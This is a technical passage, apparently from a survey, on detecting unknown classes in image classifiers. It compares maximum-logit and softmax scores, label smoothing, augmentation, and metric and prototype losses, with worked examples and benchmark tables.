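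That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Digits are easy to classify and new digits are easy to spot, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so some correlation would appear even if training made no difference. A larger experiment removes this problem by keeping the data fixed. Vaze and colleagues took published ImageNet models from five families: the convolutional VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, and the non-convolutional ViT and MLP-Mixer. They drew the unknown classes from the full ImageNet database, choosing 1,000 "easy" and 1,000 "hard" categories by their distance from the known classes in its category tree.

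| Models compared | Unknown inputs | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VGG32, three training methods, several datasets | Held-out classes | 0.95 |
| Five families on ImageNet | Easy classes | 0.63 |
| Five families on ImageNet | Hard classes | 0.88 |
| ResNets only, on ImageNet | Easy classes | 1.00 |
| ResNets only, on ImageNet | Hard classes | 0.99 |
| Four ResNets on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | 0.97 |

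The correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to detect unknown ones is nearly perfect within one model family and weaker between families. ViT departed from the trend, but its pre-training data had included some of the classes treated as unknown.

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation partly through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the images to which it gives a confidence of $p$, a share $p$ of its answers are right:

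$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

With unlimited data, the model that minimises cross-entropy is perfectly calibrated. A model with lower test error is presumably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a better warning. But this reasoning does not necessarily extend to unknown classes, because calibration concerns only images of the known ones. A perfectly calibrated bird classifier could still give every new species a confidence of 0.99.

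### What the maximum logit keeps

A more specific explanation comes from watching the embeddings during training. Vaze and colleagues trained VGG32 on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length of the embeddings of test images. Known and unknown images started with similar lengths, but the known ones grew much longer as training went on. Leaving out the offsets, the cross-entropy loss for an image of class $c$ is

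$$L = -w_c^\top f(x) + \log \sum_j e^{w_j^\top f(x)}$$

A longer embedding lowers the loss when the correct class's logit is clearly ahead, because it widens the lead. If the network tends to confuse the image with another class, a longer embedding also raises that class's logit, which adds to the loss. Training therefore lengthens the embeddings of clear images and keeps those of ambiguous images short. Vaze and colleagues suggest that images of new classes also get short embeddings, and that a stronger classifier increases the difference in length between these and the embeddings of clear images.

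The maximum logit reflects this difference in length, but MSP can fail to. For example, an invented network might have two features and four classes, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

| Image | Embedding | Length | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known species with a look-alike | (6, 5) | 7.8 | 6, 5, −6, −5 | 0.73 | 6 |
| Unknown species | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 3, 0, −3, 0 | 0.91 | 3 |

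MSP ranks the unknown bird above the known one because the unknown bird's top logit leads the next by 3, while the known bird's leads by only 1. Doubling the known bird's embedding to (12, 10) would raise its MSP only to 0.88, still below the unknown bird's. The maximum logit ranks the two correctly even without the doubling.

In practice the difference can be small. On one TinyImageNet network, switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered the open-set classification rate (OSCR) from 51.4% to 50.7%. OSCR counts a known image as correct only if the system both accepts it and classifies it correctly. The example suggests that OSCR fell because the maximum logit readily accepts birds with look-alikes, which the classifier may misclassify.

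### Better training for the baseline

Earlier work had reported an AUROC of only 57.7% for the MSP baseline on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced this to networks trained for only 30 epochs. They then improved the training of VGG32 step by step, using standard techniques from image classification. Each row of the table below includes the changes from the rows above it, and all AUROCs in the table use the maximum logit.

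| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, random crops | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random distortions (RandAugment) | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes, with restarts of the schedule | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual warm-up of the learning rate | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 84.0% |

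Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 over the whole series, but the gain in AUROC per point of accuracy varied a great deal. Moving to 200 passes added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC, while label smoothing added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 of AUROC. Label smoothing must have improved detection in some way besides making the classifier more accurate.

Better training, with the maximum logit as the score, raised the published baseline's AUROC by an average of 15.6 points across six standard benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues applied the improved training to ARPL+CS, its average differed from the plain classifier's by 0.03 points. Much of the progress that earlier papers credited to special open-set losses may therefore have come from longer or more careful training. The improved training is also practical, because Vaze and colleagues tuned the distortions and the smoothing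 for accuracy on known classes, which requires no examples of unknown ones.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Those benchmarks are small and vague about what counts as a new class. For a more demanding test, Vaze and colleagues assembled the Semantic Shift Benchmark from the ImageNet test described above and three fine-grained datasets. In the fine-grained datasets, the difficulty of a held-out class depends on its similarity to the closest known class.

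For birds, they compared species by the cosine similarity of their attribute frequencies. They drew a million random sets of 100 known species and kept the set for which the remaining species were hardest to reject as unknown.

The aircraft labels form a tree of manufacturer, family and variant, such as Airbus, A330 and A330-300. With 50 variants known, 20 held-out variants are easy because no known aircraft shares their manufacturer. Another 17 are of medium difficulty because they share a manufacturer with a known aircraft but not a family. The 13 hard ones share a family with a known aircraft, as an A330-300 does with an A330-200.

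Car classes are named by make, model, body type and year. Hard held-out cars differ from a known class only in the year, medium ones in the body type, and easy ones in the model. The medium and hard cars turned out to be about equally similar to the known ones, so the benchmark merges them, leaving 98 known, 76 easy and 22 hard classes. Vaze and colleagues consider the car levels the least satisfactory because cars with similar names do not always look alike.

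They trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset with cross-entropy, and another with ARPL. The table counts medium classes as hard.

| Dataset | Accuracy, cross-entropy | AUROC easy / hard, cross-entropy | Accuracy, ARPL | AUROC easy / hard, ARPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.2% | 88.3% / 79.3% | 85.9% | 83.5% / 75.5% |
| Cars | 97.1% | 94.0% / 82.2% | 96.9% | 94.8% / 83.6% |
| Aircraft | 91.7% | 90.7% / 82.3% | 91.5% | 87.0% / 77.7% |
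| ImageNet | 78.8% | 78.7% / 72.8% | 78.2% | 79.3% / 74.0% |

The similarity of unknown classes to the known ones affects detection far more than their number. With cross-entropy training, the hard unknown classes, those most similar to the known classes, lowered AUROC by 6 to 12 points. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points.

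For birds, they also report average precision separately for the three levels. This measure is higher when fewer known images end up among the rejected ones. It was 67.1% for easy species, 58.2% for medium and 47.2% for hard. Average precision also depends on the number of unknown images, but the medium and hard sets are almost the same size (1,004 and 991 images), so the 11-point drop between them reflects difficulty.

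Higher accuracy on one dataset than on another does not guarantee better detection. The car classifier makes about a third as many errors as the aircraft classifier, yet their AUROC on hard classes is nearly the same. Vaze and colleagues consider cross-entropy and ARPL comparable overall, but ARPL trails by about four or five points on birds and aircraft, even though the two methods' accuracy there is nearly equal.

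### How label smoothing can help or harm

Ordinary cross-entropy has a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. Label smoothing moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the target from the right class to all $K$ classes equally:

$$y' = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With 100 bird species and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, label smoothing gives the correct species a target of 0.703 and each other species 0.003. Plain cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows. With smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when the lead is about 5.5, and a larger lead raises it. Limiting the lead reduces overfitting and often improves accuracy.

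The effect of label smoothing on detection is less predictable. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues got their large gain with a smoothing value of 0.9, but on the other small benchmarks the best value was zero.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, show how it can do harm. They compared the gradients of the smoothed and the ordinary loss. For the highest logit $z_{\max}$ of an image, the difference is

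$$\frac{\partial (L_{\text{smooth}} - L)}{\partial z_{\max}} = \varepsilon\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the network's answer is wrong. Gradient descent moves a logit against its gradient, so smoothing pushes the top logit down hardest when the answer is probably right. Of two images with equal confidence, the one with the correct answer loses more of it. MSP then becomes worse at ranking correct answers above errors.

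Xia and colleagues tested this on misclassified images of known classes, not on unknown classes. Their closest test to unknown classes mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, and they kept the 10% of images with the highest confidence. The network trained without smoothing had 1,148 sketches in that group and misclassified 6.4% of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, there were 2,362 sketches, and 27.4% of the answers were wrong. The sketches are still ID, but, as with an unknown species, training did not fit the network to such images. Smoothing could inflate the network's relative confidence on unknown birds in the same way.

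### Smoothing that varies from image to image

*SmoothOperator*, by Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), replaces the fixed $\varepsilon$ with a separate value for each training image. It is an addition to losses that place embeddings on a sphere by scaling them to length one. In one of these, SpHOR, every class $k$ has a vector $\mu_k$ on the sphere, and the main part of the loss for an image with scaled embedding $z$ is

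$$L = \frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_k y'_k \lVert z-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \log\sum_k e^{-\lVert z-\mu_k\rVert^2/2\tau}$$

with a constant $\tau$. The first term pulls the image towards the class vectors in proportion to its label. The second pushes it away from all of them and does not involve the label. Smoothing therefore changes only the pull, by moving some of it from the right class to the others.

Bahavan and colleagues argue that images already well inside their class need less pull, and that images near a rival class need more. To tell them apart, they train a small linear classifier alongside the main network, without letting it influence the embeddings. Let $u$ be the highest probability it gives to a wrong class minus the probability it gives to the right one. The smoothing for that image is

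$$\varepsilon_u = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1+e^{\alpha u}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly it varies. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 8$, a clear image with $u = -0.9$ receives a smoothing of 0.60, one on the border between two classes 0.30, and a misclassified one with $u = 0.5$ only 0.01.

After this stage they freeze the network and retrain its last linear layer, the head, for 20 passes using cross-entropy without smoothing. This head produces the logits for both classification and detection. Retraining it may matter because the method smooths most where the answer is probably right, which is the pattern Xia and colleagues found harmful in a network's final logits. Confirming this would require a comparison with a head trained with smoothing.

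Bahavan and colleagues tested four losses on the three fine-grained datasets, each with and without the addition. The results below are for SpHOR with the maximum logit, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.05% → 77.29% | 82.18% → 82.96% | 70.90% → 71.52% |
| Aircraft | 85.83% → 85.91% | 85.87% → 86.08% | 76.94% → 77.11% |
| Cars | 92.93% → 93.32% | 90.36% → 90.95% | 81.17% → 81.31% |

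These gains are small, and several are within the variation between runs. The advertised gain of "up to 4.7%" is the relative increase in OSCR on hard aircraft, from 64.47% to 67.51%, with a loss that pulls images of the same class together. The absolute gain is about three points. With the same loss and score, AUROC on hard cars fell by one point.

The choice of which images to smooth also seems to matter less than the overall amount of smoothing. During training $u$ drifts towards −1, so the average smoothing rises. In a control experiment, Bahavan and colleagues gave every image in a batch that batch's average smoothing. Averaged over losses, datasets and scores, the full method improved OSCR by about 0.6 points on easy classes and 0.5 on hard ones. It beat the control by only 0.18 and 0.05 points, so most of the gain came from the rising average.

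The plain classifier of Vaze and colleagues has higher AUROCs than any of these variants on all three datasets. On birds, it reaches 88.3% for easy species and 79.3% for hard ones, while the best results with *SmoothOperator* are 83.2% and 72.6%. The comparison is not controlled, because the plain classifier used images of twice the width and height, three times as many training passes and different pre-training. It was also about nine points more accurate at classifying known birds, which fits the view that ordinary training quality matters more than refinements to the loss.

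### Accuracy gained by other means

Accurate models may detect unknown classes well because both abilities come from something else, such as a larger network. In that case, raising accuracy by an arbitrary method need not improve detection. Vaze and colleagues' strongest evidence against this explanation comes from their TinyImageNet series, in which they kept the architecture and dataset fixed, changed the training, and saw accuracy and AUROC rise together. They conclude only that they lack the evidence to reject the idea that a good classifier is all one needs. They also found the trend less clear at very high accuracy.

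The series shows that some ways of raising accuracy help. Others do not. In *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation*, Jia, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained seven architectures on TinyImageNet with several kinds of altered images. Distorting single images, for example by blanking out a patch, improved both accuracy and AUROC. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and MixUp, which blends two images, improved accuracy in all seven networks and lowered AUROC in all seven. The damage ranged from slight to severe:

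| Network | Accuracy without → with CutMix | AUROC without → with CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.16% → 87.44% | 83.84% → 83.41% |
| VGG-16 | 80.90% → 84.28% | 80.83% → 74.98% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the loss in detection performance to a change in logit size, which the maximum logit score depends on. A mixed image has two partly right labels, so training no longer favours one dominant logit. Embeddings become shorter and logits smaller, which narrows the gap between known and unknown images.

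In a larger test, *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different methods. They used 21 detection scores and eight sets of OOD images, including the hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Among models no more accurate than the standard one (76.19%), AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of these models had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to deliberately manipulated images but somewhat less accurate. Among the models above 76.19%, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08.

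Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier surveys of published models did not separate the effects of training from those of architecture and model size. That criticism applies to the ImageNet sweep of Vaze and colleagues but not to their TinyImageNet series. The two sets of results are compatible if longer training and single-image distortions improve both classification and out-of-distribution detection, while some of the methods behind today's most accurate models improve only classification.

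Part of the correlation may also come from how the overall AUROC is calculated. On average, MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified known images with an AUROC of only 67.70%. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by accuracy. If both stayed fixed, each extra point of accuracy would add 0.23 points of AUROC, even though the network would be no better at recognising unfamiliar images. GRAM, a score that uses statistics of the features in many layers, had AUROCs of 89.67% and 89.66% in the same test, so higher accuracy alone would add almost nothing to its overall AUROC.

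## The view that a classifier should learn distances: metric and prototype losses

Cross-entropy trains a network to put each image on the correct side of a boundary, but how far past the boundary the image lands hardly matters. Suppose a classifier for two bird species has weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no offsets. Two photographs of the first species, at (5, 0) and (50, 0), are 45 units apart, yet both have a loss close to zero. A photograph of the second species at (−5, 0) is only 10 units from the one at (5, 0). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, found this pattern in a handwritten-digit classifier with an embedding of only two numbers, chosen so that they could plot it. Images of the same digit were sometimes further apart than images of different digits.

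This matters for detection because the network also maps images of unknown classes into the embedding space. Xia, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition*, describe a softmax classifier as dividing that whole space into open-ended regions, one per known class. A loss on distances can instead gather each class into a ball and leave the space between the balls empty. If images of new species fall there, they can be detected by their distance from every known class. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, point out that open-set methods were already measuring such distances in networks trained with cross-entropy, which does not guarantee the clusters these methods rely on.

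Long training with cross-entropy tends to produce compact classes even without a distance loss. Papyan and colleagues described this effect in 2020 as neural collapse, and *MahaVar* (2026) summarises it. Late in training, the embeddings of each class converge on their mean, the class means move as far apart in angle as they can, and the classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that this arrangement is a global minimum of cross-entropy under mild conditions. Complete collapse requires training well past the point where the network makes no errors on its training images, though the trend appears earlier. The case for distance losses is therefore strongest for networks whose training stops before collapse.

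### Contrastive loss and its margin

The contrastive loss, which Masana and colleagues used, compares images two at a time. Let $D$ be the distance between their embeddings, and let $t$ be 0 if they share a class and 1 if they do not:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)\,D^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t\,\max(0,\ m-D)^2$$

Gradient descent pulls two images of the same class together with a strength equal to their distance $D$, so the pull stops only when they coincide. It pushes two images of different classes apart with a strength of $m-D$, until they are a margin $m$ apart. The push is therefore strongest when images of different classes are closest together. Masana and colleagues set the margin to 10 in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. With that margin, photographs of two similar sparrow species would repel each other with a strength of 8 at a distance of 2, a strength of 1 at a distance of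 9, and not at all beyond 10.

The margin stops the network from lowering the loss by pushing easy pairs further and further apart. A perfectly trained network would map all images of a class to a single point, at least $m$ away from the point for any other class. The formula does not determine where an image of an unseen class would be mapped.

### Triplet loss and the choice of negatives

The triplet loss, known from the face-recognition system FaceNet, compares three images: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class, and a negative $n$ from another class. With $d$ for squared distance,

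$$L = \max(0,\ d_{ap} - d_{an} + \alpha)$$

The loss is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin $\alpha$. It constrains only relative distances, so a class can stay wide if its neighbours are far enough away.

While the loss is above zero, gradient descent pulls the positive towards the anchor and pushes the negative away. Because the distances are squared, the push on the negative is proportional to its distance from the anchor. When two sparrows from different species have almost the same embedding, this push nearly vanishes, and most of the remaining gradient pulls the anchor and the positive together. The contrastive loss, in comparison, pushes different species apart most strongly when their embeddings are this close.

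The choice of negatives therefore matters. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5. A negative at 3 is easy and adds no loss. A negative at 0.2 is hard because it is closer than the positive. A negative at 1 is semi-hard because it is further than the positive but still within the margin. In a fine-grained dataset, random choice mostly produces easy negatives. If each of 100 species has one look-alike, a random draw from the other species picks the look-alike only once in 99 draws on average.

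Genç and colleagues chose between random and semi-hard negatives based on accuracy. Random negatives worked better on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Semi-hard negatives worked better on datasets with 100 and 200 classes, though accuracy there was still well below that of cross-entropy.

In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) compared more options on fine-grained data. For both CUB and a dataset of car models, they trained on half the classes and tested on the other half. They measured recall at 1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour in the test set belongs to the same class. Distance-weighted sampling, in the last row of the table, spreads the negatives over a range of distances.

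| Negatives for the triplet loss | Birds, recall at 1 | Cars, recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.48% | 70.63% |
| Semi-hard | 60.09% | 72.51% |
| Hard (softened) | 61.61% | 77.60% |
| Distance-weighted | 62.87% | 79.13% |

Changing only the negatives gained 4.4 points on birds and 8.5 on cars. The choice of loss mattered less than earlier papers had suggested, and a softmax loss on normalised embeddings came within about 1.2 points of the best triplet result on both datasets. Recall at 1 measures how well an embedding separates new species from each other, which is related to but different from the ability OOD detection requires, separating new species from known ones.

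### From pairs of images to prototypes

The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of images. Prototypes avoid the problem by comparing each image with one vector per class. In the prototypical networks that Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced in 2017, the prototype $m_c$ is the mean embedding of some labelled images of class $c$. The network turns squared distances to the prototypes into probabilities:

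$$p_c = \frac{e^{-\gamma \lVert f(x)-m_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\gamma \lVert f(x)-m_k\rVert^2}}$$

Training minimises $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. In the original version, $\gamma$ is 1. The method was designed for learning from few examples, since adding a class only requires averaging a few embeddings.

This formula is closer to an ordinary classifier than it looks. Multiplying out the square gives

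$$-\gamma\lVert f(x)-m_c\rVert^2 = -\gamma\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 + 2\gamma\, m_c^\top f(x) - \gamma\lVert m_c\rVert^2$$

The term $\gamma\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a linear layer with weights $2\gamma m_c$ and offsets $-\gamma\lVert m_c\rVert^2$. Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the straight decision boundaries, and they warn that such a model still divides the entire space among the known classes. Replacing logits with distances therefore does not by itself leave a region for unknown classes.

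### Convolutional prototype learning

Yang and colleagues learn the prototypes by gradient descent, together with the rest of the network. Their framework allows several prototypes per class, but most of their experiments use one. They call $-\log p_y$ the distance-based cross-entropy and add a centre term, which they call the prototype loss:

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \lVert f(x)-m_y\rVert^2$$

The centre term pulls each image towards the prototype of its own class, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They also tried replacing the distance-based cross-entropy with other classification losses. One applies a sigmoid to the difference between the distances to the right prototype and to the nearest wrong one. Another applies a penalty until the nearest wrong prototype is farther away than the right one by a margin $m$. On a set of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, every version scored between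 97.35% and 97.61%.

The gradients show how these losses affect two similar species. Let $y$ be the correct species, $r$ its look-alike, $\mu$ the embedding's squared distance to $m_y$ minus its squared distance to $m_r$, and $l = 1/(1+e^{-\xi\mu})$ the sigmoid loss with a constant $\xi$. The table gives the direction and size of the gradient descent step in the embedding, before multiplying by the learning rate, when all other species have negligible probability.

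| Part of the loss | Step in the embedding | When it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based cross-entropy | $2\gamma(1-p_y)(m_y-m_r)$ | Image clearly on the wrong side |
| Sigmoid loss | $2\xi\, l(1-l)(m_y-m_r)$ | Image on the boundary |
| Margin loss | $2(m_y-m_r)$ | Constant until the margin is met |
| Centre term | $2\lambda(m_y-f(x))$ | Image far from its prototype |

The three classification losses all move the image parallel to the line that joins the two prototypes, but with different strengths. If a bird looks very much like the wrong species, the sigmoid loss barely corrects its position, while the distance-based cross-entropy corrects it strongly.

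The distance-based cross-entropy also moves the prototypes. It pulls the correct prototype towards the image with a strength proportional to $1-p_y$ and pushes each wrong one away in proportion to its predicted probability. The loss therefore mainly separates similar species. If the probability for a sparrow image is split evenly between two species, both of their prototypes move, while the albatross prototype barely moves.

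The centre term involves only an image's own class, so it does nothing to separate classes. It would be zero if every image and every prototype lay at the same point. It can even draw two similar species together. If the network mistakes some images of species A for species B, those images lie near B's prototype, and the centre term pulls A's prototype towards them. The cross-entropy term has to counteract this, so $\lambda$ cannot be too large. Miller and colleagues avoid moving prototypes by fixing the class centres in advance. They found that fixed centres rejected unknown classes better than learned ones, especially with object photographs and many known classes.

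The factor $\gamma$ sets how quickly probability falls with distance. Genç and colleagues call it a temperature, but a larger value makes the probabilities sharper, the reverse of the usual convention. If an image lies exactly on its prototype and there is one rival, a probability of 0.99 requires the rival prototype to be about 2.1 units away when $\gamma$ is 1, and about 6.8 units away when $\gamma$ is 0.1. A small $\gamma$ therefore pushes similar species further apart in absolute terms.

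But a network can also rescale its whole embedding. Writing $u=\sqrt{\gamma}\,f(x)$ and scaling the prototypes the same way removes $\gamma$ from the probabilities and changes the weight of the centre term to $\lambda/\gamma$. Apart from the effects of initialisation, learning rate and weight decay, this ratio determines how compact the classes become relative to the gaps between them. Yang and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 1 for digits and values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1. Genç and colleagues chose a $\gamma$ of 0.1, with a $\lambda$ of 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for their larger datasets, which gives ratios of 0.1 and 0.01.

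Accuracy gives little guidance on the choice. In the digit experiment, the clusters grew visibly tighter as $\lambda$ rose, while accuracy stayed between 99.29% and 99.33%. Genç and colleagues chose both values by accuracy on known classes. A setting chosen this way may be far from the best one for detecting unknown classes.

### Equal probabilities at very different distances

Suppose the prototypes of two species lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The table gives four possible inputs.

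| Input | Squared distances to the prototypes | Probability of the first species | Distance to the nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 9 | 0.982 | 1.0 |
| (1, 10) | 101 and 109 | 0.982 | 10.0 |
| (2, 0) | 4 and 4 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| (0, 2) | 4 and 20 | 0.9997 | 2.0 |

The input at (1, 10) is ten times as far from the first prototype as the one at (1, 0), yet both get a probability of 0.982 because the squared distances to the two prototypes differ by 8 in each case. MSP and entropy therefore cannot separate the two inputs. A distance score can, but it gives the same value to (2, 0), which lies halfway between the species, and (0, 2), which clearly belongs to the first species if it belongs to a known one. A prototype model needs both a distance score and a probability.

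The same problem affects training. If a photograph of the first species lies at (1, 10), the distance-based cross-entropy would move it by (−0.072, 0), which is straight left, so repeated steps would never bring it closer to the prototype vertically. A centre term with $\lambda = 0.01$ adds a step of (−0.02, −0.20), which is mostly downwards. Without the centre term, photographs of known birds may also lie far from their prototypes, and a distance score would reject them along with the unknown ones.

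Some of the usual post-hoc scores already depend on the distance. If the logits are $-\gamma$ times the squared distances, the maximum logit is −0.5 for (1, 0) and −50.5 for (1, 10), and the energy score is almost the same as the maximum logit at each point. Genç and colleagues found that prototypes did not consistently improve on cross-entropy, but they scored their prototype networks with MSP or entropy, so they did not test the distance score.

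*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) gives each prototype a learned distance threshold and uses a sigmoid to turn the difference between threshold and distance into a separate probability for each class. These probabilities need not add up to 1. Suppose the threshold on the squared distance is 4, with the same factor of 0.5. The first species then gets a probability of 0.82 at (1, 0) and practically zero at (1, 10).

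Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on one model trained on handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknown images. With thresholds that accepted about 99.2% of the digits, the probability score rejected 96.31% of the photographs and the distance score rejected 99.99%. The result agrees with the example, but the test is very easy because the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 look very different from digits.

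### Where unknown classes land

A distance score can work only if unknown classes land away from the known clusters. To see where they land, Xia and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and then showed it Japanese characters, house numbers and photographs. Most of these images landed near the centre of the embedding space. Xia and colleagues explain that a trained network's filters work as templates for the known classes. An image that matches few templates produces small values throughout the network, which put it near the centre.

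The centre is a good place for unknown inputs as long as no known class is there. But the loss of Yang and colleagues does not control where its prototypes lie. In the digit experiment, three of the ten known clusters overlapped with unknown images. Xia and colleagues therefore add a term that penalises differences between the prototypes' distances from their common centre:

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i-\bar r\right)^2$$

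Here $r_i$ is the distance from prototype $i$ to the mean of all $N$ prototypes, and $\bar r$ is the average of these distances. If all prototypes are equally far from the centre and the classification loss keeps them apart, none can be at the centre. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, AUROC rose from 63.9% to 74.9%, and on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 86.1%. Xia and colleagues took the lower figures from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. A plain cross-entropy classifier that Vaze and colleagues trained more carefully reached 83.0% on TinyImageNet.

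There is some evidence of the same arrangement for fine-grained classes. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) plots aircraft classes from the Air-300 dataset, with the unknown classes in the middle and the known ones around them. The training was designed to produce this layout, so the plot does not show that unknown aircraft would end up in the middle without such training. The plot was also made with t-SNE, which draws embeddings in two dimensions but does not preserve the distances between them.

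The template explanation suggests that unknown classes that resemble known ones will behave differently. A new sparrow matches most of the templates for a known sparrow, so its embedding should have large values and lie near that species. Masana and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network on the digits 2, 6 and 7 with the contrastive loss and tested it on 1, 5 and 9. The new digits landed too close to the known clusters, and the FPR95 was 21.05%. This was lower than the 33.76% for cross-entropy, but the contrastive network's FPR95 was at most 0.01% on noise, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

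They then gave the network examples of 0, 3, 4 and 8 as outliers during training. The loss treated an outlier and a known digit as a pair from different classes and pushed them apart. It ignored pairs of two outliers, because pulling those together would have made the outliers a class of their own. The FPR95 for 1, 5 and 9 fell to 0.16%. The clusters already had space between them, but the network reliably placed the new digits there only after training on other unfamiliar digits.

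If a new species lands inside a known cluster, no score will reliably detect it. In the example with two prototypes, an unknown bird at (0.5, 0) is closer to the first prototype than the known bird at (1, 0) is, and it gets a higher probability. Lang and colleagues' familiarity trap, in which a network confidently assigns a new species to a known relative, is the same failure in a network trained with cross-entropy.

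### What compact classes can lose

The centre term makes distances meaningful, but it can also remove the details that would reveal a new class. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding equals $s\,v$, where $v$ is a visual trait such as how streaked a bird's breast is, and $s$ is how strongly the network represents it. The trait varies from bird to bird with variance $\sigma^2$, but has the same average in both known species. The two prototypes then have the same value in this coordinate. A bird's streaks add equally to both squared distances, softmax cancels the addition, and the cross-entropy part has no effect on $s$. The centre term adds $\lambda s^2\sigma^2$ on average, and its derivative,

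$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\lambda s^2\sigma^2 = 2\lambda s\sigma^2,$$

always pushes $s$ towards zero. A new species with far heavier streaks might start at (1, 10) and end up near (1, 0) as the network stops representing the trait. Weight decay has the same effect on the classifier's weights in the proof by Long and colleagues.

Experiments on transfer, the reuse of a trained network for new classes, support this concern. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to identify bird species or car models. The table gives the accuracies for four of the losses. Cosine softmax is a cross-entropy loss that uses only the angle between an embedding and each class's weight vector.

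| Loss used on ImageNet | ImageNet | Bird species | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 77.6% | 53.6% | 54.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 45.4% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 21.8% | 15.3% |

Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet, but classifiers trained on its fixed features were 10 points less accurate on birds and almost 24 points less accurate on cars. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses with higher ImageNet accuracy separated the classes more strongly and appeared to collapse the variation within them. The choice of loss mainly affected the last layers. When the researchers retrained the entire network on the new task, cosine softmax came within a point of cross-entropy on birds and equalled it on cars. Earlier layers may therefore still contain details missing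 from the final embedding that a detector could try to use.

Roth and colleagues found a similar effect within metric learning when they tested networks on species and car models absent from training. They measured compression by how unevenly an embedding spreads its variation over its dimensions. Across many losses, stronger compression was associated with worse recall, with correlations below −0.63. On birds and cars, recall also tended to be better when classes were wide relative to the gaps between them, whereas a centre term is meant to make them narrow.

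To test whether compression was the cause, they sometimes swapped the positive and the negative during training, so that the loss pushed images of the same class apart. With a contrastive loss, recall rose from 61.50% to 63.57% on birds and from 75.78% to 81.06% on cars. With a triplet loss, the gains were smaller, at 0.4 and 2.0 points. Like Kornblith and colleagues, they did not measure OOD detection, but an embedding that fails to separate two new sparrow species may well fail to separate a new species from a known one.

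Direct evidence on detection is weaker. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without a centre loss, which resembles the centre term. The centre loss raised accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray ran the version without the centre loss only once. Over five runs with it, the AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, so the 1.17-point drop could be chance. The detector had also trained on house numbers, one of the three kinds of unknown input in the test.

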